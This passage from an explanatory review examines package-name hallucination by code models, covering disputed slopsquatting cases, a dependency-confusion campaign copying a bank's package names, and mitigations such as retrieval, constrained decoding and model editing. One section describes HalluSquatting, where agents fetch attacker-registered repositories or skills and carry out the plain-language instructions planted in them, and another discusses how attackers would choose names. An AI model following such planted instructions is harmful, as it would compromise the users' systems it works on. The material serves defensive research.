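Some of those 22 could be ordinary projects. If models produce natural names, developers will sometimes choose the same names for new software without having seen the model's answer. This makes the 1.1% hard to interpret without a control group of equally natural names that no model had fabricated. If developers who hadn't got the names from a model published real software under the fabricated names more often than under the controls, that would be evidence that models anticipate packages people want. Churilov's comparison between published and unpublished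 names can't show this, because models had fabricated both.

Apart from the 25, the models suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware. Thirteen were on npm, which has replaced the malware with placeholders, and ten were on PyPI, where the packages are gone. Churilov calls such names natural targets because models keep suggesting them after a registry removes the malware. But the original attackers may have chosen these names because they resembled popular packages, and the models may have learned them from code or reports about the malware.

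Packages recorded as malware don't always come from criminals, either. Researchers seeking bug bounties accounted for 25–41% of the malicious packages added to the public database OSV between October 2024 and January 2025, according to the podcast notes of OpenSourceMalware, a group that tracks malicious packages. Churilov used the same database.

Another common problem is that a suspected squat may be too old to have targeted language models. According to Raj and Sahu, the registered packages their detector flagged are squats or low-quality lookalikes, but one of them, `tabula`, had its last release ten years before ChatGPT. The name with the most flags, 36 out of 179, was `pil`, which is just Pillow's import name in lower case.

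### A campaign that copied a bank's package names

Showing that an attack was slopsquatting requires evidence that models wrote the name before the attacker registered it. Reports of real attacks often use the word more loosely. Hackaday's *PhantomRaven Attack Exploits NPM’s Unchecked HTTP URL Dependency Feature* (2025) applies it to an npm campaign discovered by the security company Koi. OpenSourceMalware's podcast cites Events Channel, an npm package with 168,000 downloads, but that number has the same weaknesses as Lanyado's.

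The largest case began on PyPI in July 2026 and spread to npm the same month, according to the security company CloudSEK, which eventually linked 993 npm packages to it. In early August, the attacker published more than 700 malicious npm packages in 48 hours. Loading one of them into a program downloaded malware for Windows, macOS or Linux. OpenSourceMalware's early report on that wave, *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages*, was more cautious in its text than in its title, stating that the names appeared to be either slopsquatted or randomly generated. The Hacker News (2026) quoted this wording, but other coverage soon dropped the hedge. The headline of Loupia (2026), *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, states as fact that the packages exploited AI hallucinations.

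CloudSEK found that the 993 packages copy the names of private packages at T-Bank, a Russian bank formerly called Tinkoff, so the names probably didn't come from a model. At least 850 match prefixes the bank uses. Sonatype, another security company, had reported in *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* that many names contained terms such as `bigops` and `bnpl`, which CloudSEK identifies as the bank's internal operations tools and its buy-now-pay-later service.

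This kind of attack is called dependency confusion. A company keeps some packages on an internal registry, under names that don't exist publicly. If its software is set up incorrectly, it may also look for them on npm and install whatever a stranger has published under those names. In May, Microsoft (2026) had described 33 npm packages that imitated companies' internal names.

CloudSEK has three kinds of evidence for this explanation:

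- Some of the names include the paths of internal services for leasing, insurance and mobile banking, which are too specific for anyone to guess.
- The malware contains the addresses of three servers that belong to the bank's group.
- It tries to reach the bank's internal software store before it contacts the attacker's servers, apparently to find out whether it is running inside the bank.

OpenSourceMalware had found the same three addresses but thought they might be simple connection tests or decoys. Two OSV malware records support CloudSEK's reading. *MAL-2026-12261* (2026) describes one package as consistent with a lure for Tinkoff's build systems, and *MAL-2026-12276* (2026) notes that another imitates an internal naming convention.

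None of these reports describes prompting a model and getting one of the names back. A model might still write some of them, since T-Bank publishes part of its software and a model could extend the naming pattern just as an attacker could. But the malware was not meant for developers outside the bank who followed such a suggestion. CloudSEK also found no evidence that the attack had succeeded against anyone.

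The mistake is easy to understand because a private package name often consists of ordinary words in a regular order. Someone who doesn't know the company can't tell from the name alone whether it is a real package or one a model made up.

### Repositories and skills

In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) extend slopsquatting to GitHub repositories and to skills that agents download, and call the attack HalluSquatting. A repository's address consists of an owner and a project name. People usually remember only the project name, so an agent asked to download it has to find the owner or guess. If the agent guesses wrong and an attacker has registered that address, it downloads the attacker's files.

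Those files can contain plain-language instructions instead of a malicious program, and the agent may follow those instructions as if they came from its user.

Models invented addresses in up to 85% of attempts to copy a repository and up to 100% of attempts to install a skill. These are the highest rates for any combination of model and target, so they don't describe everyday use. Spira and colleagues then tested real coding assistants on a repository address they controlled. In eight tests of 20 runs each, the assistants downloaded the planted files in 89 of 160 runs and carried out the instructions in 55. General-purpose assistants that installed planted skills did so in 40–100% of runs, with only ten runs per test. The researchers informed the affected companies before publishing and left out details that attackers could copy.

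The choice of targets helps explain the high rates. Most of the repositories in the study were new projects that had recently become popular, and a model can't have learned who owns a project that is newer than its training text. Owners' names are also often arbitrary, like the birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' argument, so naming conventions are little help in guessing them. The user already has a particular project in mind, so the model invents a false address for something the user wants rather than something that people lack.

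### What a name is worth to an attacker

The number of people an attacker can reach through a fabricated package name depends on how many ask a question that can prompt it, how often models answer with it, and how many then install the package. A name that a model produces reliably can still be nearly useless to an attacker if hardly anyone asks the question. Suppose a model gives one fabricated name in 60% of its answers to a question that ten people ask each month, and another in 1% of its answers to a question that 100,000 people ask. The first name comes up six times a month and the second 1,000 times.

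Recurrence also determines whether an attacker can find the name. In the 2024 study, many fabricated names reappeared every time the researchers repeated a prompt, and Gooding argues that this makes targets easy to identify. A name that several companies' models fabricate is even more useful to an attacker, because a single registration reaches the users of all of them. But a name can also spread when a model writes it once and people copy it, as happened with `react-codeshift`.

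An ordinary-looking name matters most when somebody reads it before installing the package. Gooding points out that convincing fabricated names are hard to spot, especially in otherwise correct code, and that people who leave most of the programming to a model may never look at them. Eriksen thinks that most people, and agents too, approve the installation when `npx` prompts them. If nobody checks the name, even a strange one would work, though models may be less likely to suggest it.

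The attacker needs people to want the software that the fabricated name suggests, but that software can already exist. Hugging Face's tool did, as did `react-codemod` and the repositories that Spira and colleagues used. An existing product may even be a better target, because users are already trying to install it. An attacker can't exploit a function that developers lack, like `save_audio`, because they can't add it to somebody else's library.

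Attackers who choose carefully would register the fabricated names that recur most and suggest the most popular functionality. A collection of slopsquatted packages would therefore make fabrications seem closer to what developers want than they usually are, as the blog posts about Soundslice and Instant do. Churilov's 2,282 names are a fairer sample because he recorded them whether or not anyone had a use for them.

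## What corrections to the models show about the cause

Attackers can register the package names that models fabricate, so researchers have tried several ways to stop the fabrication. Their results are also evidence about its cause. If a model doesn't know the right package, showing it real names should help, but asking it to check its own answer shouldn't. If it has the knowledge but doesn't use it, both should help. If it answers out of habit regardless of what it knows, giving it an acceptable way to decline should reduce fabrication.

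### Retrieval, self-checking and fine-tuning

As part of their 2024 study, Spracklen and colleagues tried three corrections on DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and CodeLlama 7B:

1. For retrieval, they had another model write questions that each of the 20,000 most popular Python packages could help answer. A search then added the five closest matches to the prompt, each with the name of a real package.
2. For self-checking, they asked the model whether the packages it had just named were valid. If it said no, it had to answer again without them, up to five times.
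3. For fine-tuning, they trained the model further on 560,000 answers from their main experiment, after removing the fabricated names.

| Fabrication rate | DeepSeek Coder | CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Retrieval | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Self-checking | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| All three | 2.4% | 9.3% |

Retrieval halved CodeLlama's fabrication rate, but self-checking barely changed it, because the model classified most names as valid and so corrected few. CodeLlama therefore seems to have lacked the relevant knowledge. DeepSeek Coder improved about as much from checking its own answers as from seeing real names, so it probably had some knowledge that it wasn't using.

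Fine-tuning worked best but made the models worse at programming. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, DeepSeek Coder's score fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's from 19.6% to 16.4%. It is also hard to tell why fine-tuning worked, because the training answers seem to have come from all the models in the study, including GPT-4. They may have taught the two models new package names as well as a preference for real ones.

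### Retrieval can also mislead

Djire and colleagues compared seven defences that leave the model itself unchanged, using eight small models and four languages. Retrieval lowered the average fabrication rate from 29.7% to 18.1%, but its effect depended on the language:

| Average fabrication rate | No defence | Retrieval | Self-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 22% | 11% | 19% |
| JavaScript | 23% | 36% | 18% |
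| Ruby | 35% | 12% | 32% |
| Rust | 38% | 13% | 33% |

The large gains in Ruby and Rust are consistent with missing knowledge as the cause, since models have probably seen less code in those languages. In JavaScript, retrieval made seven of the eight models worse, which the researchers suspect was due to their npm index or search settings. Package names from a search can mislead a model, as irrelevant documentation did in the work on cloud functions.

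Five of the defences only change how the model picks its next token. One of them, DoLa, amplifies what the later layers add to the earlier ones, on the theory that later layers hold more of the facts. If fabricated names came from surface patterns overriding stored facts, DoLa should have lowered their rate. Instead, the average rate rose to 38.0%, mainly because the two DeepSeek models did badly. On the other six models it was about 23%, close to the 22% from always choosing the most likely token. The researchers used the same settings for every model, so this is only weak evidence against the surface-pattern explanation.

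When the models were told to install packages that don't exist, fabrication rates rose sharply, and retrieval or self-checking gave the lowest rate in 29 of 32 combinations of model and language. Methods that only change how the model chooses tokens did poorly, because the false name in the prompt makes the same name likely in the answer and these methods don't check whether it exists.

Gemma 3 4B gives the clearest sign of unused knowledge. When the user supplied a false JavaScript package, 88.6% of the packages the model named were fabricated. Self-checking lowered this to 31.0%, although the model still named nearly as many packages. So it could replace most of the false names when it checked them. On ordinary JavaScript requests, self-checking made almost no difference (14.6% against 14.4%).

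Not every model can do this. Self-checking raised DeepSeek Coder 6.7B's rate on false JavaScript names from 73% to 86%, and its rate on ordinary Python requests from 12.6% to 26.4%. The same model had benefited slightly from self-checking in the 2024 experiment, so how well a model checks itself evidently depends on how the researchers ask.

### Blocking names that aren't on a list

A stricter approach makes it impossible for the model to write an unlisted name. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PackMonitor*, give the example of a model that recommends `google-protobuf` for Protocol Buffers, Google's format for exchanging data. Python code imports it as `google.protobuf`, but the package is `protobuf`. Their system works like this:

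1. In advance, it turns a list of 706,618 PyPI names into a map of which characters can follow which.
2. While the model writes, it watches for a `pip install` command in a code block and leaves all other text alone.
3. When the model starts a package name, the system keeps only those tokens that could lead to a listed name and sets the probability of all others to zero. After `google-`, it would allow `cloud`, but not `protobuf` unless some longer name on the list began that way.
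4. It allows a space or a new line only when the name is complete.

The fabrication rates of five small models fell from 3.3–8.4% to zero. Answers took 7–28% longer, adding at most about 0.6 seconds. HumanEval scores didn't change, but the test consists of writing short functions, which rarely need an install command, so the system had almost nothing to interfere with.

Liu and colleagues also retested the fine-tuned models from the 2024 study and measured even larger losses on HumanEval, with DeepSeek Coder falling from 72.6% to 45.7% and CodeLlama from 18.3% to 4.3%. The models also often failed to follow formatting instructions, so the fine-tuning had changed much more than their choice of packages.

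The zero doesn't show what causes fabrication, because the system would produce it with any model, even one that had learned nothing about packages. It also doesn't show whether the packages suit the task. A model that has already written `google-` can't go back and write `protobuf`, so it has to complete the name of some other package that starts with `google-`. The user then installs the wrong software, whereas the fabricated name would have produced an error.

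Researchers could still use the system as a test by recording what a model writes when its first choice is blocked. If it usually wrote the right package, the model had learned it, and the fabricated name had been only slightly more likely. If it wrote something unrelated, it probably hadn't. The paper counts the packages the models named but not how many were right.

### Making real names more likely

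Two newer methods change the model itself, but much less than ordinary fine-tuning does. In *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that fabrication is "not simply caused by a lack of package knowledge". In their example, Llama 3.1 8B recommends Python packages for working with tools from ECMWF, a European weather centre. It names the real packages `cffi` and `iris`, but also `ecmwfr` and `pyeawr`, which aren't on PyPI. The researchers describe this as a blurred boundary between valid and invalid names.

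One of those names, `ecmwfr`, has a simpler explanation. It is a real R package for downloading the centre's data, and the model probably recalled it from its training text and put it in the wrong language.

The researchers' method, BOUND, tries to sharpen the boundary:

1. They collect 50 prompts, run each five times, and sort the packages in the answers into real and fabricated ones.
2. They calculate how strongly the model leans towards the fabricated names as it starts its answer, using the formula `R = LSE(fabricated) − λ × LSE(valid)`. LSE (log-sum-exp) merges the scores of several tokens into one number close to the highest of them, and λ sets how much the valid names count.
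3. They find the five weight matrices in the network that affect `R` the most.
4. They add a small number of trainable values to those five matrices. Training then makes the real names more likely and the fabricated ones less likely, while keeping the model's other behaviour as close as possible to the original.

They tested BOUND on three models, using only prompts that had led to fabrications in more than half of the attempts. The starting rates are therefore much higher than in everyday use:

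| Average fabrication rate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 training prompts | 44.6% | 9.0% |
| New prompts asking for packages | 44.2% | 15.3% |
| New prompts asking for `pip install` commands | 33.4% | 22.0% |
| New prompts asking for code | 26.2% | 22.8% |

The drop on new prompts is the best evidence so far that missing knowledge isn't the whole cause. Fifty examples can't teach a model the right packages for hundreds of other tasks, so the edited models must have made better use of knowledge they already had. They may have become better at telling real names from fabricated ones, or just learned to stick to familiar packages. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it counts any real package as valid, even if it doesn't suit the task.

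Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 50 prompts carried over less well to new prompts. DeepSeek Coder's rate fell from 41% to 2% on the training prompts, but only from 44% to 21% on new ones. The 2.7% in the 2024 experiment may also partly reflect memorization, because the training answers came from the same collection of prompts as the main experiment.

The small improvement in code is harder to interpret. To find out which packages the code needed, the researchers had the unedited model translate the code's import statements into package names, and that step may have introduced some of the remaining fabrications.

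Editing a model with BOUND took less than two minutes, the changes take up 731 kilobytes, and single-attempt HumanEval scores changed by less than 1.5 percentage points.

### Learning from a yes or no

*LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called adaptive unlearning. The model answers a prompt, and a program looks up each package the model names in a copy of PyPI's package list. Training then makes the real names more likely and the fabricated ones less likely, while keeping the rest of the text about as likely as before. When a prompt stops producing fabrications, the model rewords it and the cycle repeats.

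In one example, the user asks for a fast web framework that supports WSGI and ASGI, two standards for connecting Python programs to web servers. At first the model is very likely to recommend `wsgi` and `asgi`, nonexistent packages whose names come straight from the prompt. By the end of training it almost never recommends them, and `uvicorn` and `wsgiref` have gone from very unlikely to almost certain.

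The training used no outside text about packages. It reinforced real names that the model had written itself, and the only new information was whether each name was on the list. So the model could already produce suitable names such as `uvicorn`, but fabricated ones were taking their place.

The researchers also ran each half of the training alone on two DeepSeek models:

| Fabrication rate | 7B model | 16B model |
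|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.2% | 27.8% |
| Only making real names more likely | 12.1% | 24.1% |
| Only making fabricated names less likely | 12.4% | 7.1% |
| Both | 2.6% | 6.1% |

The smaller model needed both halves of the method. For the larger one, suppressing fabricated names accounted for nearly all of the effect, which suggests that it had plenty of real names to use instead. With the full method, the smaller model's average score on coding tests rose slightly, from 67.0% to 68.6%, while the larger model's fell from 77.4% to 73.2%.

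However, Spracklen and colleagues trained on only 20 prompts and tested on 40 rewordings of the same tasks, so the models may have learned only which packages those tasks need. BOUND's results on new tasks are better evidence that a correction can carry over.

### None of these methods teaches a model to decline

A model can reduce its fabrication rate to zero by never naming a package. Some of the methods that BOUND's developers used for comparison did almost that. After ordinary fine-tuning, for example, Llama 3.1 fabricated no packages when asked for install commands, but it didn't name any real ones either. BOUND had a similar problem without the part of its training that reinforces real names, and the share of answers with at least one real package fell from 82% to 15%.

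The researchers reasonably treat this as a failure, because their prompts came from the 2024 study's requests, which were based on descriptions of popular packages, so a good answer was usually available. But as a result, these experiments hardly test the reward hypothesis. They reward a real name over a fabricated one and never reward the model for saying that no suitable package exists. PackMonitor even prevents the model from saying so once it has written `pip install`.

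A better test would mix ordinary tasks with tasks that no package can do, and reward the model for pointing out the latter. Yin and colleagues did something similar for missing tools, and fabrication fell.

### A name that exists can still be wrong

All these studies use a registry to decide which names are real, which is risky when strangers can add names to it. If an attacker has registered a fabricated name, PackMonitor will allow it. Adaptive unlearning will even train the model to recommend it, a problem its developers call oracle poisoning. They advise using a copy of the registry that someone has checked for names registered this way.

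A registered package can also be harmless but unrelated to the task, like the old table formatter `tabula` when the user needs `tabula-py`. Even the papers' examples of good answers have this problem. `iris` counts as a valid answer to the weather question, but the weather library Iris is on PyPI as `scitools-iris`. `wsgiref`, which adaptive unlearning made the model almost certain to suggest, already comes with Python.

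Existing package names are also easy to hit by accident. Schipper searched a month of his own coding agents' transcripts for install commands. His first script mistakenly picked up the ordinary words "installation", "both" and "binaries", and all three were registered names. The only name missing from the registries was that of a tool he had never published.

*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) presents a detector that checks a package's age, its number of releases and whether it names an author, as well as whether it is registered. In 1,734 pieces of code from six models, the detector raised ten warnings that a simple registry check would not have raised. All ten concerned two recently registered packages with no author listed. The detector gave each only about a 30% chance of being a problem, and the researchers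 don't claim that either is malicious.

Raj and Sahu's detector gets 82% of its signal from the number of maintainers and whether the package links to GitHub. A handwritten rule with two conditions worked just as well. An attacker who knew the rule could easily add a maintainer and a link.

A package's age is harder to fake, but checking it catches only some mistakes. A test for suspiciously new packages would flag one that an attacker registered last week, but also an honest developer's first release. It would miss `tabula`, which dates from 2012. A rule against packages without recent updates would catch `tabula`, but would also reject old software that still works.

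Approved lists deal with both problems more directly. A company can review the packages it uses and block everything else, and PackMonitor can use that list instead of all of PyPI. Spracklen and colleagues call curated lists blunt and reactive, because someone has to keep checking and updating them. A short list is also more likely to lack a package that does what the user wants. A model that can only write approved names will then recommend the wrong one, when the right answer is that nothing on the list is suitable.
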